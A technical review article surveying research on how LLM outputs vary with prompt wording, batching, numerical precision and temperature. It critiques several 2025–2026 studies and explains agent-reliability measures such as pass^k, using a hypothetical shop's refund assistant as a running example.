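Changing a template rarely changes the question, but rewording the question can, so researchers who reword it have to show that the correct answer is still correct. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced medical terms with synonyms or restructured the sentences, and used similarity scores to check the results. Some replacements were sound, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". But the paper also gives "stethoscope", the instrument, as a replacement for "auscultation", which means listening to the body. If a model's answer changes after such an edit, the new answer may be correct for the reworded question.

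Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions per condition. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original wording to about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with restructured sentences. In the abstract, Alkaeed warns of models that "break down" and of dangerous advice, but a drop of five or six points in samples of 100 is weak evidence for such warnings. Two of the medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, were designed to classify text rather than write answers, and Alkaeed doesn't explain how they answered the questions.

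In one of Alkaeed's examples, the instructions asked for a structured reply with a field named "answer". When the vocabulary changed, the model gave the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is". A program looking for "answer" would have found nothing, even though a doctor would have understood the reply.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked meaning much more carefully. They point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. So they used models that estimate whether one sentence follows from another, and required each question and its rewording to follow from each other. They started with 200 medical exam questions and ten rewordings of each. Of these 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after two LLM judges and a clinician reviewed them.

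Alkaeed and colleagues tested these rewordings on 16 open models, some general and some with extra medical training. Medical training didn't consistently make models more or less stable. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers. One small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, averaged 95% confidence on questions from one of the two sources but answered 64% of them correctly.

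They read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, the method Hua and colleagues criticise. The criticism applies less here because the options and the closing "Answer:" stayed the same in every version, so a template that discouraged single letters would have affected all the rewordings alike. One drawback of the careful filtering is that it keeps the rewordings whose equivalence is easiest to confirm, which may also be the least likely to confuse a model.

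These rewordings also may not resemble what people write. Language models or synonym tools produced them in all three studies, and the questions came from benchmarks. Real customers forget the order number, describe two problems at once or stop mid-sentence. Many of their messages also differ in content. "Kettle broke want money back" doesn't mention that the kettle arrived cracked, so the customer could have used it for a year before it broke. If the refund model escalates that message but approves the longer one, it may be right both times. To measure sensitivity to real wording, the shop would have to collect pairs of real messages and have its staff decide which pairs deserve the same outcome.

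### High scores and stable scores

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, ran a much larger experiment with 12,000 tasks in programming, mathematics, creative writing and other fields. A model rewrote each task in ten ways, two for each of five strategies: paraphrasing, adding irrelevant background, changing the style, making the request vaguer, and adding typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each task, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its 11 scores. They fitted this line:

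mean = 93.60 − 1.083 · standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in mean scores between tasks. Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law and suggest that the language of the prompt affects both quality and stability in common ways.

A simpler explanation would also fit this line. Suppose good answers to any task score about 94, and rewriting a task can make its answers worse but rarely better. Bad answers then lower the mean and raise the standard deviation. If five answers to a task score 94 and the other six score 74, the mean is 83.1 and the standard deviation is about 10. The fitted line predicts a mean of 82.8 for that standard deviation. The correlation may therefore show only that scores have a ceiling and some answers fall below it.

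The scores are also a doubtful measure of sensitivity to wording. Grok-4-fast scored all 11 answers together and was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. This would create some spread in the scores even if the answers were nearly equal in quality. The vaguer versions of the request, with phrases like "if applicable", also differ slightly in meaning, so an answer that follows them literally may score badly against the original.

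Xie and colleagues then looked for words that were common in tasks with high and stable scores. They found technical terms and explicit instructions such as "compare and contrast", and built an agent that adds both to a prompt. In programming tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose from 77 to 83. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell by more than half, but the mean fell too, from 79 to 73.

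Part of this gain comes from asking for something narrower. "Write a python function to sort a list" allows many good answers, while the agent's version names one sorting method. For a puzzle about mountain peaks, the agent's version gives the model the variables to set up and the loop to write, which is much of the solution. The shop could also benefit from replacing "decide whether a refund is fair" with the exact conditions for approval. This kind of change helps by settling a choice that the old instruction left open, so it doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to two wordings of the same instruction.

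### Which models are more stable

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Their five templates differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Instead of counting changed answers, they measured how words combine to influence the model's score for the correct answer. For two words, such as "lay" and "eggs", the interaction is

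I = v(both words) − v("lay" only) − v("eggs" only) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model can see only those words and the template. If each word simply added its own effect, I would be zero. The same calculation works for larger groups of words.

In one example, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the options included chickens and dogs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model was no longer combining the words it needed to answer correctly.

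Qin and colleagues score a model by how much its important interactions change between templates, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so even the most stable one changed a great deal. Four factors went with lower scores:

- Models with instruction training did better than the raw models they came from.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same series.
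- Models that use all their parameters for every token did better than "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts.
- Prompts with worked examples did better than prompts without them, and the first example usually helped most.

The four factors mainly steadied interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words, which changed most to begin with, improved little.

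The implications for users are less clear. Models with lower scores did tend to give more consistent answers, but even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important interactions in Qin and colleagues' examples changed, which a customer would not notice. The formula also fits any model exactly because it only rearranges the model's outputs on partly hidden questions, so it needn't correspond to separate steps inside the model. The advantage of size conflicts with what Cao and colleagues found when they scored the answers directly. The advice about worked examples is the easiest to act on, since the shop can add one to its template and see whether the refund decisions become more consistent.

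### Why equivalent prompts diverge

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain sensitivity by treating the model as a mathematical function. As a prompt passes through the model, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. At a given layer, two wordings of the same question produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁, and the remaining layers turn each into a probability for the next token.

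If h₀ and h₁ are close together, calculus gives an approximation for the difference in the log probability of the correct token:

log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The product of two lists of numbers can't be larger than the product of their lengths, so

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

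approximately. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 5 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5, which multiplies or divides the probability by at most 1.65. Two wordings would be sure to get nearly the same answer if the model moved their hidden states together or if its later layers hardly reacted to the difference.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models, each with at most about four billion parameters. In one of them, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers.

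The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's lists to length 1 before comparing them, and two lists of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. The distances of 70 must come from unscaled lists, which often get longer from layer to layer anyway. The rising limit doesn't support the conclusion either. The two prompts produce one fixed difference in the final log probability, whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a higher limit is only a looser one. The approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and 70 may be too large.

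Liu and Chu also copied the hidden state of one prompt into the model while it processed the other. In one model, the average difference in the log probability of the correct token fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through. A difference of 2.49 means that one wording made the correct token about 12 times as probable as the other, and 0.73 means about twice as probable. They take this as proof that the distance between hidden states causes the sensitivity. But copying a hidden state almost has to make the outputs more alike, because everything the model computes passes through its hidden states, and copying it later leaves fewer layers in which the outputs can separate again. The experiment shows that the hidden states carry the difference between the prompts, but it doesn't explain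 why the model failed to remove that difference.

Another problem is that their multiple-choice results measure the probability that the correct letter comes next. Some of their 12 templates end in "Answer:" and others end with the last option, so part of the difference in scores between templates may reflect how likely the model was to write a letter at all. This could also explain why the template affected most of the models' scores more than the question did.

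In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases that replaced one to three words. A typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a light paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. If larger models behave the same way, a shop that tests its assistant only on tidy paraphrases will miss the edits that disturb it most.

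### Training models to ignore wording

Sadrieh's master's thesis examines whether training can make a model less sensitive. Across four models, Sadrieh found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the combination of template and example. This agrees with the hand grading in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where averages stayed steady while results on individual questions changed. So the shop can't solve the problem by searching for the one best template, because a template that improves results for broken kettles may worsen them for late deliveries.

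The obvious remedy is to train the model on several phrasings of each task. Each training example produces a gradient, a small push up or down on every parameter. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings of the same task pushed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the pushes, which cancelled out about a fifth of their total size.

Sadrieh adapted two methods for merging separate models. Prompt-TIES drops the smallest pushes, finds the direction with the most support and averages only the pushes in that direction. If four phrasings push a parameter by +3, +2, +2 and −3, the ordinary average is +1. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −3 and gets about +2.3. Prompt-DARE drops pushes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

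When Sadrieh trained all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement is partial, since halving the variance lowers the standard deviation by only about 30%. Mixing phrasings into the training data raised accuracy most but didn't reliably reduce the variance. Two other approaches penalise the model during training, one when its outputs differ between phrasings and the other when its hidden states do. Their benefits didn't carry over to tasks unlike the ones in training.

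A company that rents its model from another usually can't retrain it this way. It can search for better prompts, correct for the model's known biases, or ask each question in several phrasings and combine the answers. As Sadrieh points out, these measures don't change the model, so the company has to repeat the prompt search for every new task and pay for every extra phrasing.

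## Experiments that repeat the same request, and what low temperature changes

Repeating a request is a simpler test than rewording it, because researchers don't have to show that two wordings mean the same thing. They send identical text many times and count the different outputs. The outputs should differ at temperatures above zero and be identical at temperature zero. In practice they often differ even at zero, because of how computers round numbers and how servers handle many customers' requests at once.

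### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add those numbers can change the sum. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and if it then adds another 4, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010.

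*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example of eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all within about 10^-16 of zero. Each logit in a language model depends on many sums with thousands of terms, so changing the order of addition shifts the logits slightly. That can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied.

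Timing is a common explanation for why the order would change between two runs of the same request. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, has many cores working at once. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the order to such "thread scheduling", and Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from the paper as an example of the common view.

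The lab rejects that view. GPUs can add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but the routines that compute a language model's output normally don't. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

### How other customers' requests change the output

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A single request would leave most of a GPU idle, so servers combine requests from different customers. The software then divides the work in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums for different requests. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results, which changes the order of addition.

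The same batch therefore always gives the same output, but each customer controls only one request in it. The kettle message might share the server with three other requests on Monday morning and with thirty on Tuesday evening. Most servers lack batch invariance, the property that the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others the server processes with it. The lab adds that the problem affects models running on ordinary processors as well as on GPUs.

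Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, provide independent evidence that batching, rather than timing, changes the output. They ran each text twice on its own and once in a batch of 32. In every valid experiment, the two solo runs chose the same tokens throughout. In the batch, a model with half a billion parameters changed its top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05. If timing were the cause, the solo runs should have differed too.

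They also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths. Batching changed nothing at any of three batch sizes when the texts were 512 tokens long, but with 256-token texts it changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of positions. A team that tested only with 512-token texts would conclude that its server was repeatable.

Researchers disagree about whether output varies more in larger batches, but they compared different things. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, changed the other requests in the batch at each batch size and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and found less variation in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a solo run and found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The results give no reason to rely on either small or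 large batches to make the output repeatable.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The 992 diverged at later tokens. When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

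The 80 answers differ in wording, but the test doesn't show how many differ in substance. Both birthplaces, for example, are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. The lab also used only one prompt and one model. Yorke's reruns of an LLM judge at temperature zero are more like a refund decision, because each comparison ended in a win or a tie. About a fifth of those outcomes changed across the reruns.

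Long texts are much more likely to diverge than short ones. If each token has a chance f of changing, a text of n tokens stays identical with probability

(1 − f)^n

if the changes are independent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty provide figures to check this with. They trained their small model on school mathematics problems and compared 256 solo answers with batched ones. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and the top token changed at 197 of about 30,000 positions, so f is about 0.65%. The formula then predicts that 54% of the answers should diverge, and 53.8% did. At the same rate, almost every text of 1,000 tokens would diverge.

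A refund decision of two or three tokens is far less likely to vary between runs than an essay, unless "approve" and "escalate" are almost equally probable. But if the model reasons for a thousand tokens before it decides, the text can diverge at any of them, and the decision may depend on that text.

### Numerical precision

The order of addition matters less when a computer keeps more digits. Servers commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a logit of 20.06 must be rounded to 20 or 20.125. FP16, another 16-bit format, stores ten binary digits after the leading one, and FP32, which uses twice as much memory as either, stores 23.

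Yuan and colleagues show a pair of BF16 runs at the point where their texts diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit gap of 0.125. In the other, a single step of 0.125 had removed that gap, leaving "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%.

They used greedy decoding to run four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 12 server set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The last column gives the changed tokens that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted in their half-billion-parameter model when they ran requests in a batch of 32 instead of one at a time.

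| Format | Step between 16 and 32 | Spread on AIME'24 (30 competition problems) | Spread on MATH500 (500 problems) | Changed tokens out of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.125 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.016 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000002 | 0 points | 0.12 points | 0 |

With only 30 problems, 9.15 points is a little under three problems. That is still a large spread, since deciding whether each answer was right by a fair coin toss would give a standard deviation of 9.13 points. For this model on these problems, one greedy run in BF16 was no more reliable than one random draw. The spread was 4.6 points for the other reasoning model and below 2 points for the two models that answer without long reasoning.

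The average was much steadier on MATH500 because it has more problems. But in BF16, the reasoning model in the table still wrote different texts on different set-ups for more than 90% of those problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues also tested temperature 0.7, running each of the 30 AIME'24 problems 16 times. The standard deviation of average accuracy across set-ups was up to 1.9 points, which they attribute mostly to limited numerical precision. But random sampling alone can give the average of 480 attempts a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. At this temperature, rounding may prevent an exact repeat, but it adds no visible variation beyond that from random sampling.

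### Which tokens are at risk

Fu and colleagues measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models (8 to 12 billion parameters) and four types of processor. They recorded the ten most probable tokens at each position, stopping where the texts first diverged.

Most of the probabilities hardly moved, and only about 1% varied by as much as five percentage points. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied most in the middle range, roughly between 20% and 80%. The softmax function explains this. If only two tokens matter and one has probability p, then a small change in the gap between their logits changes p by approximately

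p · (1 − p) · (change in the gap)

The change in probability is largest when p is 50% and almost zero when p is close to 0% or 100%. If the gap changes by 0.125, a probability of 50% rises to 53.1%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.1%. The pattern was the same in all four models and on all four processors, which is consistent with the formula.

Fu and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to estimate the risk from a single run. If the shop's provider reports token probabilities, the shop can run each refund request once and send its staff those for which "approve" and "escalate" had similar probabilities. If the model reasons before deciding, the shop would also have to check the tokens in the reasoning, which is harder because many of the close probabilities there concern harmless choices of words.

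They also conclude that rounding can substantially affect the text at temperatures above zero. I doubt this matters much in practice. If the software is choosing at random between two tokens at 50% each, a change to 53% would take hundreds of runs to notice. Rounding matters most at temperature zero, where greedy decoding has removed the other source of randomness and the same change can make the software always choose a token it would otherwise never choose.

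### The cost of repeatable output

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they can't be adjusted to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed an eight-billion-parameter model generating 1,000 short texts on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary server software and 55 with the lab's first batch-invariant version. An improved routine for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds.

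LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used server program, that builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work. In 50 trials per test, the ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with two of its three attention routines, and 45–55% longer with the third. LMSYS compares its 34% with a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines Lab, but the comparison is rough because the workloads differed. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results, and hoped to reduce the slowdown to below 20%.

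Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a batch-invariant server can give a different result on a different GPU or software version. At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models, or models that spread one computation over more than two GPUs.

Running everything in FP32 makes divergence rare, but it doubles memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged across set-ups.

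Another approach, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's MarginGate, runs the model in the ordinary fast way and recomputes a step under fixed conditions only when the top two logits are so close that the choice of token could change between runs. On a model with eight billion parameters, it had to recompute 18.6% of the steps to make every text repeatable.

Only the server's operator can apply these methods, so a company that rents access to a model can ask the provider for a repeatable mode but can't add one itself.

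### Random but repeatable

Software can also repeat a random output exactly, because programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. Many developers therefore expect a fixed seed to make a model's output repeatable at any temperature.

Rounding can make this fail too. Suppose "approve" has a probability of 49.9% and the software picks it whenever the random number is below 0.499. The random number is 0.500, so the request goes to a human. In a different batch, rounding raises "approve" to 50.1%, and the same random number leads to an immediate refund.

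SGLang's deterministic mode makes sampling repeatable by combining batch-invariant routines with a separate seed for each request. It uses the seed to compute a random amount for each token, adds that amount to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking each token is exactly its softmax probability. The same request with the same seed then produces the same text, even at temperature 1.

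This would help the shop investigate complaints. If the assistant wrongly denied a refund, a programmer could replay that run exactly, provided the shop had saved the seed and the model's full input. It wouldn't make wrong denials any rarer. The shop could also search for a seed that gives good results on its test messages, but it would mostly be selecting random draws that happened to suit those messages, and they wouldn't work as well for new customers.

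### Training a model to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train near-ties out of the model so that rounding would have less to act on. Language models normally learn by minimising a loss, L_CE, that is high when they give the correct next token a low probability. They added a penalty for small gaps:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, m is the gap they want and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the gap is at least m, the penalty is zero. They measured how far batching moved the gap and set m to twice the shift that only one position in a thousand exceeded.

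On the school mathematics problems, the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The penalty widens the lead of whichever token is ahead, whether or not it is correct. An earlier version was designed to widen the correct token's lead instead, but it made near-ties more common because it often raised that token from third or seventh place until it was almost level with the leader.

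Training reduced the number of changed tokens by 35%, but the remaining changes happened at gaps as wide as before. It also didn't help on programming tasks. By the formula for long texts, about 98% of 1,000-token texts would still diverge at the new rate, so the reduction would matter little for long answers. The experiments trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters, and larger models might respond differently. For now, this method reduces variation a little but leads to more wrong answers.

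### A report of perfect consistency

Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 short arithmetic problems, such as (45 − 12) · 3 + 7. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, each model answered every problem four times. At temperature zero, it answered every problem only once, because Grover assumed that greedy decoding was deterministic. The paper reports "perfect consistency" at temperature zero, but one answer per problem can't measure repeatability, so this result doesn't contradict the other experiments.

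Even with four greedy runs, Grover's measure could have missed changes because it is based on the standard deviation of accuracy between runs, which stays low if as many answers turn from right to wrong as from wrong to right. All three models ran on one GPU with no outside customers, and the models that followed the instructions wrote very short answers. Greedy decoding may well have been repeatable under those conditions, but it may not be on a busy commercial server.

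### Is the most probable answer more often right?

Developers also lower the temperature hoping for better answers. When a decision depends on one token, greedy decoding (temperature zero) makes the model always right on requests where the correct token is the most probable, and always wrong on the others. Suppose the refund model chooses between two outcomes and gives the correct one a probability of 70% on six requests and 30% on four. It is right 54% of the time at temperature 1 and 60% at temperature zero. With five requests of each kind, it is right half the time at either temperature.

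If the model writes something before it decides, greedy decoding may not give the decision it would reach most often. Suppose it begins its reasoning with "The policy" 55% of the time and then approves in 60% of those cases. Otherwise it begins with "The customer" and always escalates. Over many random runs, it escalates 67% of the time, but with greedy decoding it always begins with "The policy" and then approves.

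In Grover's experiment, temperature made little difference to accuracy in the two models trained to follow instructions. Mixtral got 30.4% of the problems right at temperature zero and 30.3% at 1.0, while Qwen2.5-3B got 11.7% and 12.1%. Only OLMoE, which had no such training, did worse at higher temperatures, falling from 5.8% to 3.8%. Lowering the temperature also did little to make Mixtral reply with only a number, as instructed. The model did so 58.8% of the time at zero and 56.7% at 1.0.

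Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, showed more clearly that agreement between runs can fall while accuracy barely changes. They asked an eight-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting 296 questions about future events, ten times each at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. Over the same range, the average share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%.

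The 30% can't be quite right. If all correct answers count as the same answer, the most common answer must be at least as frequent as the correct one, so average agreement can't be lower than average accuracy. Perhaps some equivalent answers were counted as different, or the 30% belongs to a higher temperature at which accuracy had already dropped. The general pattern is still plausible, because an open question about the future has many possible wrong answers, and a higher temperature may just replace one with another.

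Even at a temperature of 0.2, where the runs agreed most, almost two thirds of the forecasts were wrong. The model's stated confidence stayed near 50% at every temperature up to 1.6, even though its runs contradicted each other more as the temperature rose. A user therefore could not have relied on low temperature or the model's stated confidence to tell which forecasts to trust.

### Questions about long documents

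*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which covered 35 open models and used 172 billion tokens. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. A program created fictional facts in a database, wrote documents from them and asked questions with known answers, so the grading needed no LLM judge. Some questions were about people or things that didn't appear in the documents. Any specific answer to one of these was made up, which Roig calls fabrication.

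Each model answered the questions eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but the lowest fabrication rate in only 42. Roig concludes that a temperature of zero can increase fabrication for most models.

That conclusion overstates the case, because it compares zero with the best of three other temperatures. If temperature had no effect, zero would come out best in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, which is 22 or 23. It came out best far more often than that on both measures. The results show that zero isn't always best, but they don't show that any particular higher temperature is usually better at preventing fabrication.

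The differences were also small. With the shortest documents, about 32,000 tokens in total, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was around two percentage points, compared with 72 points between the best and worst models. Even at its best temperature, the median model made up an answer to about a quarter of the questions about missing facts. The best model did so 1.2% of the time. The shop would gain much more by choosing a better model than by adjusting the temperature.

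Roig also found that changing from NVIDIA to AMD processors altered overall accuracy at temperature zero by less than one point in seven models. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that individual texts change with the hardware, because many changes can cancel out in an average over many questions. Some averages did change, however. At temperature zero, one model fabricated answers to 24.0% of the questions about missing facts on one NVIDIA server and 21.6% on another with the same type of GPU.

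The strongest argument against temperature zero in this experiment is that some models, when given long contexts, repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The table shows how often this happened in four of the worst-affected cases.

| Model and length of the documents | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
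| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

For GLM 4.7, endless answers were 48 times as common at temperature zero as at 1.0. Once a repeated phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it, while random sampling eventually picks something else. With the shortest documents, most models almost never failed this way at any temperature. A short refund message and a page of policy are therefore unlikely to cause the problem, but an assistant that reads a customer's entire history might have it. The shop should at least set a length limit and treat any answer that reaches it as a failure. All 35 models had open weights, so the rates may not apply to commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

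### What the shop can expect from temperature zero

Temperature zero removes the random draw, so most of the remaining variation between identical requests comes from rounding. This makes faults easier to find. Unless the model's top choices are nearly tied, the same message will either always work or always fail, and one test will usually show which.

Lowering the temperature doesn't correct a model that scores the wrong answer highest. If "deny" has the highest score for a customer who deserves a refund, greedy decoding picks it consistently, even if the customer asks again in the same words. At a higher temperature, another attempt might approve the refund. Developers who want to take a vote among several runs also need those runs to differ.

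Low temperature also doesn't protect customers from the effects of wording. Hua and colleagues found these effects even though they used greedy decoding for all their tests. Agents can still be inconsistent at temperature zero, because one early difference can change which tool they call and everything they read afterwards.

A shop whose model ignores the temperature setting, as Claude 5 Sonnet does, can't use that setting to request greedy decoding. It has to send each test message several times and count how often the outcome is right. Ten runs are a reasonable start, but a message that fails one time in five will still pass all ten about 11% of the time.

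## Tests of whole agents: repeated runs, injected faults and longer tasks

An agent takes many steps, so it has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers a single question. Researchers test this by giving an agent a complete task in a simulated workplace. They then repeat the task, reword it, break some of the agent's tools or make the task longer.

The test closest to the refund assistant's work is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. A language model plays an airline passenger or a shop customer who wants something, such as an earlier flight. The agent talks with this customer, follows the company's written rules, and can read and change a database. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should, so an agent that replies politely but doesn't record a required refund fails.

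### Succeeding every time

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, warn against running a task once, seeing it succeed and declaring the agent ready, because the same agent might fail three times out of five. They use a stricter measure that comes from τ-bench. This is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. Its lenient counterpart, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

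pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Versions A and B of the refund assistant were both right 80% of the time, but A always failed on the same two requests, while B failed one time in five on each request. Version A's pass^8 and pass@8 are both 80%. Version B has a pass^8 of 17% and a pass@8 of almost 100%. A wider gap between the two measures means the agent is less consistent.

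Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is the useful measure for a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep one that works. When eight customers report a cracked kettle, the shop needs its agent to handle every report correctly, so it should look at pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed.

Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes. The usual estimator is

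C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The table shows the results for an agent that succeeded in eight runs out of ten.

| k | Groups with only successes | All groups | Estimate of pass^k | 0.8^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 56 | 120 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
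| 8 | 1 | 45 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The two methods nearly agree at k = 3 but differ by a factor of almost eight at k = 8. To see why, suppose p is 0.8, so that the true pass^8 is 0.17. In ten runs, the agent succeeds ten times with probability 11%, nine times with probability 27%, eight times with probability 30%, and less often with probability 32%. The estimator gives 1, 0.20, 0.02 and 0 in these four cases. Weighted by probability, these values average 0.17, so the estimator is right on average, but most single experiments give an answer that is far off. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 0.29 on average, which is too high because experiments with nine or ten successes pull the average up.

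No formula can fix this, because eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a p anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.975, and so with a p^8 from 0.002 to 0.82. Averaging over many tasks helps, since the estimator's errors on different tasks tend to cancel, but the estimate for any one task remains unreliable. With only five runs, the estimator can't be used for pass^8.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

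Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, ran the broadest of these tests. They built agents from 15 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. The answer must match the expected one exactly.
- The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

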